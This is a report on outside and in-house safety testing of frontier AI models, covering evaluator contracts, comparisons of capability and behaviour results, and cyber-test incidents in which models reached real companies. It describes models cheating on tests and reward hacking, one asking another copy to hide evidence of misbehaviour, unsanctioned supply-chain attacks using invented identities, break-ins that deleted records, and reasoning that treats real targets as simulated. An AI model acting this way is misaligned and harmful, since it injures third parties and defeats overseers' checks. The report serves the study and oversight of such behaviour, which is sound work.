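In its playbook, OpenAI says the published report on a test of an AI agent should state the claim, the type of task, the exact system tested, the budget, the harness and the checks for error. The list doesn't include who paid the evaluator, how many days the evaluator had, or whether the developer approved the text, so a report could follow the playbook and still omit the facts a reader needs to judge the evaluator's independence. The playbook also leaves open how to test whether a model tends to deceive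 people or pursue goals of its own.

In 2025 the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organisations, also published a standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent outside tests. According to Charnock and colleagues, it says testers must have "sufficient technical access to assess the specific system characteristics being evaluated". Where relevant, the developer should also share its system prompt, information about the training data, earlier in-house results and known weaknesses. The forum recommends that testers be able to retrain a model if its users can. Users can retrain gpt-oss, so by that standard its outside evaluators should have been able to do so before its release.

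AEF-1 gives evaluators something to cite when they negotiate, but its word "sufficient" is open to argument. Charnock and colleagues note that the standard doesn't specify when testers need each kind of access. The standard will also have little effect unless evaluators turn down jobs that don't meet it, and evaluators that want repeat work may be reluctant to refuse.

### Terms at other companies

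Anthropic does not appear to have published similar excerpts from its contracts with outside testers who assess its models before release, so their publication rights and pay are mostly unknown. They have sometimes had less time than testers at OpenAI. Apollo Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Anthropic has been more open with documents. When METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of a model sabotaging the company's work, Anthropic supplied the unredacted report and a draft of its own staff's critical review, answered written questions, and let METR interview key employees. METR (2025) tried to mark where its conclusions relied on this private evidence. The gpt-oss reviewers had a one-hour question session, though their task was also narrower.

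Other developers disclose less. In the Future of Life Institute's survey, xAI said it had commissioned no independent tests of the model in question before release, and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI preferred not to name its evaluators. That set of answers also includes OpenAI's, but none from Anthropic or Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind also appears not to have published its standard terms for outside assessors.

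Google has, however, taken part in an experiment on keeping test questions secret from the developer, a problem that contracts handle badly. Evaluators who test a closed model normally send their questions to the developer's servers, and a developer that kept the questions could train its next model on the answers. OpenAI offers to delete the data on request when this is technically feasible, but the evaluator has to trust it to do so. In August 2026, AVERI, a non-profit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini with prompts that Google could not see, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). The test system also hid Google's model from AVERI and used hardware checks to confirm which software was running. AVERI still had to trust Google for part of the process.

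## In-house and outside tests of the same OpenAI models

Outside tests reveal most about a developer's own testing when both examine the same model. OpenAI's releases allow this comparison for three models: GPT-5 (August 2025), GPT-5.6 Sol (2026) and GPT-6 Astra (2026). Outside testers mostly agreed with OpenAI about what these models could do, but agreed less about how they behave. For Astra, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) got a result that pointed in the opposite direction from OpenAI's.

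### How OpenAI tests a model before release

OpenAI's tests follow its Preparedness Framework, a policy on abilities that could cause severe harm. The framework covers biological and chemical weapons, hacking, and AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to do AI research. Each area has two thresholds, High and Critical. In biology, a model reaches High if it could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat, and Critical if it could help an expert develop a dangerous new one or could do all the engineering without a person. In hacking, a model reaches Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal.

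OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes alignment tests that a new Astra model must pass before staff can use it internally. The tests measure whether the model follows its instructions and stays within its limits. OpenAI introduced this requirement after its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a test in July 2026.

OpenAI then measures the model's abilities, often with questions that outsiders helped to write. It uses four tests to help decide whether a model is High in biology. Most of the thresholds on these tests are close to the score of an expert at the 80th percentile.

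| Test | Threshold | Astra's score | Score if refusals count as correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Correcting published lab protocols | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Hands-on laboratory knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Correcting unpublished lab protocols | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

Astra crossed three of the four thresholds, so OpenAI treated it as High. The third result depends on how OpenAI counts refusals. The test has 60 questions, and the two scores imply that Astra answered 38 correctly and refused 16. Counting every refusal as correct gives the highest score Astra could have reached. But Astra answered 38 of the other 44 questions correctly, or 86%, so it would probably have crossed the threshold if it had answered all 60. Testing a helpful-only model would have settled this, and OpenAI used one for several of its Critical tests in biology.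 Astra crossed none of the Critical biology thresholds, which OpenAI calls preliminary and set partly by surveying 14 outside experts.

OpenAI's self-improvement tests include 41 bugs from its own research, each of which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. Astra solved 78% of them, below the High threshold. Outsiders could not easily build this test because the bugs come from OpenAI's private experiments.

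OpenAI also attacks its own safeguards, partly with GPT-Red, its automated attacker. One part of this work for Astra used about 200,000 hours of computing on A100-class chips, not counting the computing the attackers needed.

Finally, OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviews an internal report on the safeguards and makes a recommendation, and the company's leaders decide. The OpenAI Foundation's safety committee can stop a release. Outside testers have no vote, and OpenAI doesn't explain in the card how much weight it gives their results.

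### The results side by side

METR (2026) published its own account of testing Sol. Most of the outside results for Astra first appeared as summaries in OpenAI's card.

| Model and risk | OpenAI's result | Outside tester, access and time | Outside result | Published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, AI research | Consistent with METR's, according to OpenAI | METR: early access; time not given | Serious risk unlikely | Summary in the launch system card |
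| Sol, self-improvement | Below High | METR: final and "railfree" versions, chain of thought; time not given | Below Critical, but no reliable time horizon | 26 June 2026 |
| Astra, biology | High, below Critical | SecureBio: versions with and without safeguards; time not given | Record virology score, gains on longer tasks | Launch day |
| Astra, hacking | Critical | Irregular: tests without internet access; time not given | Solved 86 of 226 real-world challenges, none on fully hardened targets | Launch day |
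| Astra, prompt injection | 0.21% of attacks succeeded | Gray Swan: version with safeguards on; time not given | 8.5% chance of a break within 15 attempts | Launch day |
| Astra, deception | Fewer misleading reports than Sol | Apollo Research: near-final version, chain of thought; three days | Far less falsification than Sol, but weak evidence | Launch day |
| Astra, staying within limits | No attacks on forbidden targets in a planted test | AISI: simulated tests; time not given | Unrequested attacks, more often than earlier OpenAI models | Launch day, with a fuller post 25 days later |

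Only Apollo's entry gives the time allowed for testing. Without that figure, a reader can't tell whether a tester found few problems because there were few or because it ran out of time.

### GPT-5

OpenAI's outside testers for GPT-5 included Irregular on hacking, SecureBio on biology, Apollo Research on deception and METR on autonomous AI systems. OpenAI gave the hacking and biology testers versions with and without safeguards. OpenAI treated gpt-5-thinking, the version that reasons before it answers, as High capability in biology and chemistry.

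METR considered three ways GPT-5 might contribute to a catastrophe. One was by making AI researchers more than ten times as fast, which could set off a rapid and poorly controlled increase in AI abilities. Another was "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and keeps running outside human control. METR concluded that neither of these was likely, even if OpenAI continued to improve similar models in small steps.

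METR's conclusion supported OpenAI's decision to release GPT-5, but the margin was wide. For GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a slightly later model, METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, meaning the model would complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. The plausible range was 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Even the top of that range is less than a working day, so the estimate could have been off by a factor of two without changing METR's conclusion. The uncertainty was much greater for Sol.

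### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's test has more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR fits a curve to the results, which in simplified form is:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here *t* is the time a task takes a person, *h* is the time horizon, and *β* describes how quickly the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. That chance is one half when *t* equals *h*.

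When a model does well on the longest tasks, a small error in the slope, *β*, would change the estimate greatly. Suppose Tern, the hypothetical assistant, completes 80% of tasks that take a person eight hours. Its time horizon is 32 hours if *β* is 1 and 128 hours if *β* is 0.5. Without tasks that long, METR would have to extend the curve well beyond its data.

Sol also cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its usual harness. METR counts both reward hacking and the use of forbidden methods as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put exploits in its early submissions to reveal the hidden tests used to grade its work. METR therefore calculated Sol's time horizon in three ways.

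| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

How a tester counts cheating can greatly change the estimated time horizon. Suppose Tern attempts 20 tasks that each take a person eight hours. It solves six honestly, fails six and cheats on eight. If cheating counts as failure, Tern's success rate is 30%, so its time horizon is probably below eight hours. If cheating counts as success, the rate is 70% and the horizon is probably above eight hours. If the tester ignores the eight cheating attempts, the rate is 50%, but it is based on only 12 attempts.

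METR did not consider any of its three values a robust measurement. Its usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, may underestimate Sol because a model that cheats on a task might also have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits Sol with programming skill for stealing answers, and gives a figure far beyond the range that METR's tasks can measure. Excluding cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work.

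METR still concluded, from the long-term trend in AI abilities and other test scores that OpenAI had shared, that Sol could not fully automate AI research and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. Because METR relied partly on OpenAI's own evidence, its agreement with OpenAI is less informative. METR's conclusion was also weaker than OpenAI's, which placed Sol below the lower threshold, High.

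Outside testers agreed more clearly that Sol cheats. The Decoder reports that AISI found it cheated in 12.6% of runs in hacking tests, second to GPT-5.4's 14.1%. AISI saw no clear link between a model's ability and how often it cheated, and thought training methods had a large effect. OpenAI had seen similar behaviour inside the company and told METR about it. In some incidents, Sol tried to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour.

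METR was somewhat reassured that this misbehaviour was open, because if OpenAI could catch Sol cheating, it would probably also catch a model with more dangerous aims. But METR said it might worry more if later models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. It said an ordinary pre-release test can't rule this out, since the tester would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. Ten weeks later, OpenAI released a model that misbehaved much less in its tests.

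### Astra in biology and hacking

The virology results can be compared unusually directly because OpenAI and SecureBio appear to have used the same 322 questions, which SecureBio supplied. OpenAI's main score counts refusals as wrong, while SecureBio's excludes them. If OpenAI also excluded refusals, its score would be about 60%, close to SecureBio's 57.8%. With 322 questions, chance could easily produce a gap of that size. SecureBio's test therefore confirmed OpenAI's result, though any flaw in the questions would affect both scores.

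SecureBio's longer tasks showed improvement from Sol to Astra that OpenAI's Critical tests missed. On OpenAI's test of predicting how changes to a virus shell affect its function, Astra scored almost the same as Sol. But when SecureBio asked for working copies of biological AI models described in published papers, Astra's helpful-only version reached 83% of the published performance, compared with 69% for Sol. Astra was also the first model SecureBio had tested that could design usable proteins within the test's limits on time and computing. SecureBio's first comparison covers only six tasks, and neither of its results shows that Astra is Critical. But they suggest that Astra improved more at carrying out long biology projects than at making predictions.

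OpenAI's and SecureBio's results differ more on Astra's biological safeguards. On its own tests, OpenAI rated 99.8% of the model's answers to the most severe requests as safe, and 97.0% of its answers to requests with both harmful and legitimate uses. SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for Sol. The two organisations used different questions, and an answer can be safe without being a refusal, so Astra's answers to the other 17% were not necessarily dangerous. Still, SecureBio's lower figure shows that a score near 100% partly reflects the developer's choice of questions and its definition of success.

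OpenAI's in-house hacking test produced a more alarming result than the outside one. OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used browser and gave it the source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts could supervise but not offer ideas. After 29 hours, Astra had a working attack on a version that turned out to lack some of the usual protections. It needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the official release. OpenAI reports that the attack could run commands on a computer when the browser opened a file. Astra also took full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

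Irregular's tests, described in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, also showed a large improvement from Sol to Astra. Success on easy challenges involving real products rose from 14% to 63%, and on medium ones from 15% to 30%. Astra completed nine of ten longer attack scenarios at least once, compared with six for Sol. However, Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, and Astra solved none of the seven hardest challenges.

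OpenAI's definition of Critical depends on hardened targets, so Irregular's results alone might have left Astra below the threshold. OpenAI's and Irregular's results may differ because of the targets, or because of the time and computing each side allowed. A less worrying result from an outside test is a poor reason to relax if the developer could try harder. OpenAI was right to give more weight to its own successful attacks, because one working exploit shows that the model has the ability even if many other attempts fail.

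### Astra's resistance to attack

OpenAI's own testers also had better access than outsiders when looking for jailbreaks. Four private red-teaming firms, which the card doesn't name, could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each attempt. They found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for success. OpenAI's team could also read the model's chain of thought and the internal rules that the safeguards enforce. OpenAI reports that it found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, then added protections against them. Its published account doesn't show whether those jailbreaks would have met the criteria it applied to the firms' findings.

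The outside result for prompt injection was less favorable. On OpenAI's own test, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% for Sol to 99.79% for Astra, so the attack success rate fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21%. If attempts were independent, an attacker with 15 tries would succeed at least once about 44% of the time against Sol and about 3% of the time against Astra.

Gray Swan tested both models with 1,810 attacks selected from its contests and estimated a 27.0% chance of at least one success in 15 attempts against Sol and 8.5% against Astra. That is a threefold improvement, compared with about fourteenfold on OpenAI's test after the same adjustment. OpenAI had trained Astra to resist the same kind of automated attacker that it used in its test, so Astra probably had more practice against those attacks than against Gray Swan's. Gray Swan confirmed that Astra was more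 robust than Sol, but its result suggests the in-house test overstated the gain.

### Astra's behaviour beyond its instructions

When OpenAI released Astra, it claimed the model was better aligned than Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes Astra as stronger at "staying within its authorized scope". Part of the evidence came from a simulation of 54,218 coding tasks based on past work by OpenAI's staff. OpenAI's automated monitor flagged 34 serious cases of misbehaviour by Astra and 73 by Sol. Chance is unlikely to explain a difference that large, but the comparison depends on another AI model correctly judging what counts as serious.

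Apollo Research also found less misbehaviour in Astra than in Sol. In a simulated research task, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), compared with 36 of 100 for Sol. However, Astra mentioned possibly being tested in 41.1% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings and in 50.6% at the highest. A model that behaves well when it suspects a test may behave differently in ordinary use. Given this awareness and its three days of testing, Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against Astra's alignment.

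The results on hacking outside the permitted area are harder to reconcile. In OpenAI's version of the test, a model received an extremely difficult hacking task and could find an easier but forbidden target in the surrounding test system. Sol mounted a substantial attack on the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs at maximum reasoning effort, while Astra never did.

AISI's test also placed Astra in a difficult hacking exercise after earlier attempts had failed, but this time internet access seemed to be on by accident. Other AI models simulated every tool and website, so Astra could not harm anyone. Astra sometimes tried a supply-chain attack, which plants malicious code in software that other people's programs rely on. It wrote such code for open-source projects unrelated to the exercise. It also invented identities to deceive the projects' developers and made useful contributions first to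 gain their trust.

According to OpenAI's card, this happened in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly. At the lower rate, 10,000 similar runs would produce about 40 cases, although few customers would give a model tasks like these.

On 28 September, AISI reported that Astra attacked outsiders more often in its test than earlier OpenAI models did, although Astra behaved much better than Sol on OpenAI's own test.

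OpenAI penalised cheating and unauthorised actions during training, which may have taught Astra to avoid shortcuts inside a test without teaching it to leave other people's software alone. Part of the increase may also come from greater skill, because a supply-chain attack takes many steps and a more capable model is more likely to complete one even if it is no more willing to try.

Astra may also have realised that AISI's internet was fake. It often considered this possibility and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. The result would be much less worrying if Astra attacked only because it knew nobody could get hurt. AISI didn't know whether this was so and was running further experiments. It also noted that other developers' models had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting outside their limits. In the runs that AISI checked for attention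 to the rules, Astra always considered what the exercise allowed. It often asked for permission but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies.

AISI's result contradicts the broad claim that OpenAI drew from its measurements, though it doesn't show that the measurements were wrong. Astra stayed within its limits better than Sol in some situations but broke them more often than earlier OpenAI models in another. To its credit, OpenAI published AISI's findings in its card on the day of release, but it didn't mention them in any of the seven points in its shorter safety overview. Six days later, OpenAI expanded the card's discussion of its limitations, adding a warning that finding no failures in its tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

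### A comparison with Anthropic

Anthropic's models have shown similar problems in outside tests. In AISI's study of cheating, Claude Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1% of runs and Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to The Decoder. These rates are lower than those of OpenAI's models, but high enough to distort a capability score. AISI also investigated why Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, pursued an unsanctioned supply-chain attack during the institute's own tests. Anthropic has also given outside testers little time. Apollo and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, similar to the three days Apollo had with Astra.

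### Effects on release decisions

OpenAI has said outside assessments have shaped its release decisions, but its published accounts of GPT-5, Sol and Astra don't appear to identify any outside result that delayed, restricted or stopped a release. A result could have had such an effect without this being made public, for instance if a tester's early warning led to more training. OpenAI released Astra while AISI was still trying to establish what its most worrying result meant.

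OpenAI's own findings clearly affected the release. Because OpenAI concluded that Astra was Critical in hacking, the model needed protections against both malicious users and its own harmful actions. OpenAI added monitoring that can pause or end a conversation when the model seems to be acting against its user's wishes, and limited the most sensitive hacking abilities to approved users. On self-improvement, OpenAI's card reports no METR test of Astra, so readers have only the company's own evidence that the model is below High.

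Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a problem with GPT-5.5's safeguards before releasing the model earlier in 2026. OpenAI also said that outside red teamers had confirmed that the final version blocked every serious hacking jailbreak they had verified. But AISI was unable to test that version properly, so it could not confirm that the fix worked.

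## Irregular: cyber tests that reached real companies

Irregular ran its September tests of GPT-6 Astra without internet access. Some of its earlier tests should also have been offline but weren't, and models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real companies.

Irregular is an Israeli company that measures how well AI models can hack, usually before their release. Dan Lahav, a former IBM researcher, and Omer Nevo, formerly of Google's research department, founded it in 2023 as Pattern Labs. According to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026), it raised $80 million in September 2025 at a reported valuation of $450 million and has about 35 employees. The Information reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind hired it to find out how people might use their models for cyberattacks or fraud and recommend ways to prevent this. Meta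 is also a customer.

### How the tests work

In Irregular's capture-the-flag tests, the prompt gives the model a fictional scenario in which hidden data, called the flag, is on another machine in the network. The model may use any method to retrieve the flag. Testers repeat each challenge and record the share of runs in which the model produces the flag.

Testers can also count the challenges a model solves at least once, as Irregular did for Astra's longer attack scenarios. That count tends to rise with the number of runs.

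Irregular's harder tests simulate a whole company. *Addressing Recent Incidents*, which Irregular published in August 2026, describes a test of whether a model could help a malicious employee steal data from the simulated company's main database. The model has to explore the network, find the keys it needs, extract the data and try to avoid detection.

Before a release, Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations on the new model and at least one other model for comparison, and finishes within 48 to 72 hours. The Claude runs that reached real companies each involved 10 to 34 hours of active work, and 35 people could not read thousands of records of that length in three days. Existing monitoring tools are of limited help because they raise alarms about the hacking that a model is supposed to do in the test. If a model goes onto the internet and never finds the flag, its score looks like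 an ordinary failure.

Developers often reduce a model's safeguards for these tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that its models ran without the filters and monitoring that protect its public products. Unlike helpful-only models, they still had their safety training, so they could have refused to continue.

### The open connection

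The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but Irregular had not set up the isolation as intended. In one test, the fictional target also had the same name as a real company's website. Irregular says it normally checks for such matches and missed this one because the site was not widely known.

Irregular's instructions included the target's addresses inside the simulated network, and most runs stayed inside it. But some models had trouble reaching the simulated target and looked elsewhere. Anthropic's prompts did not limit where Claude could search for the flag.

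Irregular sometimes allows internet access on purpose to make its tests more realistic, since real attackers have it, according to Calcalist's *We still have a lot to improve*. This may be why Anthropic blames a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. Perhaps Anthropic expected an offline test while Irregular used a setup that allowed access, but neither company has confirmed this.

### The four developers' accounts

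**Anthropic** has published the most. It found four incidents, in seven runs.

| Claude model | What it did | How it responded to signs that the target was real |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Opus 4.6 | Broke into an outsider's machine and read one person's personal information | Almost never considered that the machine might have nothing to do with the test |
| Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked the company that shared the target's name, downloaded user data and deleted records | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
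| Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package that 15 real systems installed, then used one victim's credentials to get further into its systems | Argued that it was in a simulation and continued |
| Internal research model | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application | Stopped after concluding that the target was real |

The Opus 4.6 incident happened in January 2026, months before the others. The model had accidentally made its own target unreachable. CBS News' *Another Anthropic model gained access to the open internet, company says* reports that it then tried eight times to end the task, but a fault in the setup prevented it from quitting. The session ended only when the model reached its usage limit. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* adds that the model considered the possibility of an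 unrelated victim in only 1% of its reasoning blocks.

Anthropic's first account understated at least one incident. In July, the company reported that Opus 4.7 had taken credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of live data. It did not mention the deleted records until its September account.

**OpenAI** (2026) reported in August that one of its models, which it did not name, exploited a basic weakness in a real website that had the same name as the fictional target, then found and used credentials to operate the site. Relying on Irregular's investigation, OpenAI reported no known effects beyond the site's own data.

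This may well be the site that Opus 4.7 attacked, since Irregular says models from several customers targeted the same one. If so, competing developers' models broke into one small company because of a name Irregular made up.

**Meta** gave few details. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Willison, 2026) quotes a Meta spokesperson who blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" and said the model had exploited a security vulnerability at another company. *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* (Mann) identifies the model as Muse Spark 1.1 and reports, citing an unnamed source, that it changed the other company's internal systems. Meta released the model in July (SiliconANGLE, *Meta’s Muse Spark 1.1 hacked an external organization during cybersecurity test*, 2026). Meta promised a full report once it had gathered the facts, but does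 not appear to have published one.

**Google** has confirmed that Gemini broke into three companies' systems in May. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular attributes the break-ins to the same issue as the other developers' cases. Google does not appear to have published its own account of what Gemini did or whether Gemini noticed that the targets were real.

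### How the incidents came to light

Anthropic began searching its records after OpenAI disclosed its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 23 July | Anthropic starts its search and stops all its cyber evaluations |
| 24 July | Anthropic has identified three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic tells Irregular and contacts the affected organisations |
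| 29 July | Irregular tells OpenAI about its case |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its case |
| 9 September | Anthropic discloses the January incident |
| By 19 September | Google confirms its case |

Accounts differ on whether Anthropic or Irregular noticed the problem first. Anthropic's account that it did is more convincing, because it gives dates for each step and because Irregular told CNBC that Anthropic had discovered the problem, according to Globes. Irregular's August post says it identified the problem "as part of our review" and mentions working with a customer, but doesn't say which of them found it. Constantin reports that Irregular told the relevant developers in late July, which could suggest that Anthropic learned from Irregular. OpenAI and Meta both say they heard from Irregular.

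Anthropic initially reached two of the three organisations described in its July account, and neither had detected the intrusion. The January break-in had gone unnoticed for about six months when Anthropic started its search, which also missed it. Anthropic found it in August while assembling more records for METR.

Anthropic then ran a much larger search, covering about 481 million transcripts of its models' actions. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million of them, which Claude then reviewed. Anthropic says the review found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The result is reassuring, but it depends on one Claude model recognising another's misbehaviour.

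### What Irregular has explained

On 3 November, Lahav blamed human error and time pressure. He said the isolation controls "were not set up as they were intended for the specific tests", according to Bloomberg. He also said the fix was straightforward and took less than a day, though the incidents in Irregular's tests date back to January.

Time pressure is a plausible cause because Irregular has to deliver results quickly. If the developers' release schedules set the deadlines, they may share some of the blame. Lahav's explanation does not show who made the error, which setting was wrong, or why nobody tested the isolation.

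In its August post, Irregular reported only a rate for the incidents, fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's July figures are consistent with this, at six runs out of 141,006, or about 1 in 23,500. However, Anthropic's total includes every run in which Claude could have reached the internet, and the risk was probably much higher in runs where Claude could not reach its simulated target.

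A rate of 1 in 10,000 is also less comforting for a company that runs so many tests. The chance of at least one incident would be about 39% over 5,000 independent runs and about 86% over 20,000.

The same post says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic says each of the three incidents in its July account involved a different fictional scenario. The matching name explains the attacks by Opus 4.7, but not the malicious package from Mythos 5 or the internal model's scan of 9,000 targets. The cause common to all three incidents is the open connection.

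The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem* quotes several security specialists who found the post inadequate. Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, objected that incidents with a shared cause are still separate incidents. He also noted that the post gave no dates, named no one responsible for the fixes, and gave outsiders no way to check them. Justin Elze of the security consultancy TrustedSec said Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before selling tests.

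Irregular has still not published the total number of incidents, their dates, or a technical explanation of the failure. It promised a white paper on running such tests safely but does not appear to have released it. Lahav published an 11,000-word essay in August, but Bloomberg says it dealt with the future of AI security rather than these details.

### Configuration error or misbehaving models?

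Lahav says that the configuration was at fault and that the models did not subvert any safeguards. The developers' reports support this account of how the models reached the internet. None describes a model breaking through the isolation in Irregular's tests, whereas OpenAI's models did break through isolation before they reached Hugging Face. Anthropic also believes its incidents would not have happened if the tests had been offline as intended.

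Some models kept attacking when they had good evidence that the target was real, which an open connection does not explain. In July, Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. It partly withdrew that judgement in September, saying it had relied too much on what Claude said it believed. It now says the models showed biased reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that justified continuing, and recklessness, continuing to pursue their task even when this could cause harm.

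Anthropic tested its first explanation by restarting the models from points in the original runs and changing the evidence in front of them. If Mythos 5 had attacked only because it mistook the internet for a simulation, clearer signs of reality should have stopped it. Those signs made it acknowledge possible harm more often but hardly changed its actions, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of Mythos 5 that were shown the same outputs one at a time, without the earlier context, were much more likely to conclude that the systems were real.

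Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but assumed that the test allowed the attack, because the name matched and it could reach the site. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model attacked much less often. A prompt that clearly listed the permitted targets might have prevented this incident even with the connection open.

In July, Anthropic was somewhat optimistic about the internal research model because it had stopped on its own. But when Anthropic restarted that run, the model continued its attack in most of the new runs, so it may have stopped the first time by luck.

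Anthropic also built a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 scenario. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that the environment was simulated, so the 30% figure may overstate how often they would do so on the real internet.

These experiments contradict Irregular's claim that the incident shows nothing notable about any particular model's behaviour. Some models were easier to stop than others, and one needed overwhelming evidence before it would stop. The configuration error gave the models access, and their behaviour made the consequences worse.

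Anthropic investigated its own models, so its conclusions need an outside check. METR agreed to investigate for an initial eight weeks, with access to transcripts and staff. METR published a report on Anthropic in November, but The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* notes that this report was separate from the investigation of the hacking incidents. METR does not appear to have published findings on the incidents yet.

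The other developers have released too little for a similar analysis. OpenAI says its model mistook the real website for part of the simulation. Anthropic said much the same about Claude in July but changed its mind after running experiments. OpenAI has not published the transcript or any comparable experiments, so its explanation remains untested.

### One supplier for four developers

Constantin argues that the common problem behind the four disclosures was the management of one supplier, though they looked like four companies losing control of their models. Sharing a supplier made the mistake much more harmful. If each developer had used a different vendor, one vendor's faulty isolation would have affected only one developer's tests.

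A shared supplier can also spread errors. If a challenge is broken or a model can look up the answer online, the score may be wrong for every developer that uses the test. The results in several system cards would then seem to confirm one another when they contain the same error.

Sharing a vendor also has benefits. Claude and GPT are easier to compare when both are given the same test, and Anthropic's discovery led Irregular to warn its other customers within days. If each developer had used a different vendor, the others might never have searched their records.

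But the public received no such warning. On 7 August, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reported that Irregular had declined to say whether the problem affected any other clients. Irregular now says it had told the relevant developers in late July, so it probably knew about Google's case by then. In its August post, Irregular said it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not confirm its case until September. A vendor with several customers has a commercial reason to let each one choose when to go public, even when outsiders need to know sooner.

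### Who should have checked the isolation?

Irregular built the test environments, so it was in the best position to check that they were offline. Anthropic supplied models without their usual filters and wrote the prompt that told Claude it had no internet access. Anthropic could have insisted on proof that this was true. Trying to reach an outside website from inside the test environment might have revealed the problem before the first run.

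Anthropic accepts that either company could have caught the fault by checking the connection, monitoring the runs or reading more transcripts. It says it is treating the repairs as if they were its own responsibility. Meta's public statement blamed Irregular. In a letter to Meta on 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) challenged that view by questioning Meta's own containment and how it authorises tests with reduced safeguards.

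None of the contracts is public, so outsiders can't tell who was formally responsible for verifying the isolation. A developer can delegate this work, but it still decides whether to hand over an unreleased model before anyone has verified the isolation.

The legal position is also unsettled. Neither the developers nor Irregular could authorise attacks on third parties' systems. Martin reports that none of the companies answered questions about possible legal action or contact with the police. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint.

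### Changes to outside cyber testing

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July. It soon restarted the internal ones and had resumed external tests of unreleased models by 31 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the runs had ended.

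Anthropic has asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to follow new rules:

- Tests run offline by default, with a connection only to the model itself, and someone verifies this before each evaluation.
- The tester first has the model look for ways out of the test environment, under close human supervision and with no internet access.
- The tester confirms that the challenge has a solution, because a model with an impossible task is more likely to look outside the test.
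- Every prompt states which targets and actions are allowed and which are not.
- A monitor watches the run, ends it if the model goes out of bounds, and alerts a person.

Reliable isolation would have prevented all four of Anthropic's incidents. However, the published rule does not specify whether Anthropic or the tester must verify the isolation, so each could again assume that the other had checked.

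The rule on prompts also covers their wording. Testers should write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the instruction still applies if the isolation fails. A model that is told it has no access and then finds a working connection may conclude that the connection is fake.

The rule on solvable challenges would have been less useful in January, because Opus 4.6 broke its own target during the run. A working way to quit might have prevented that incident, but the published rules don't require one.

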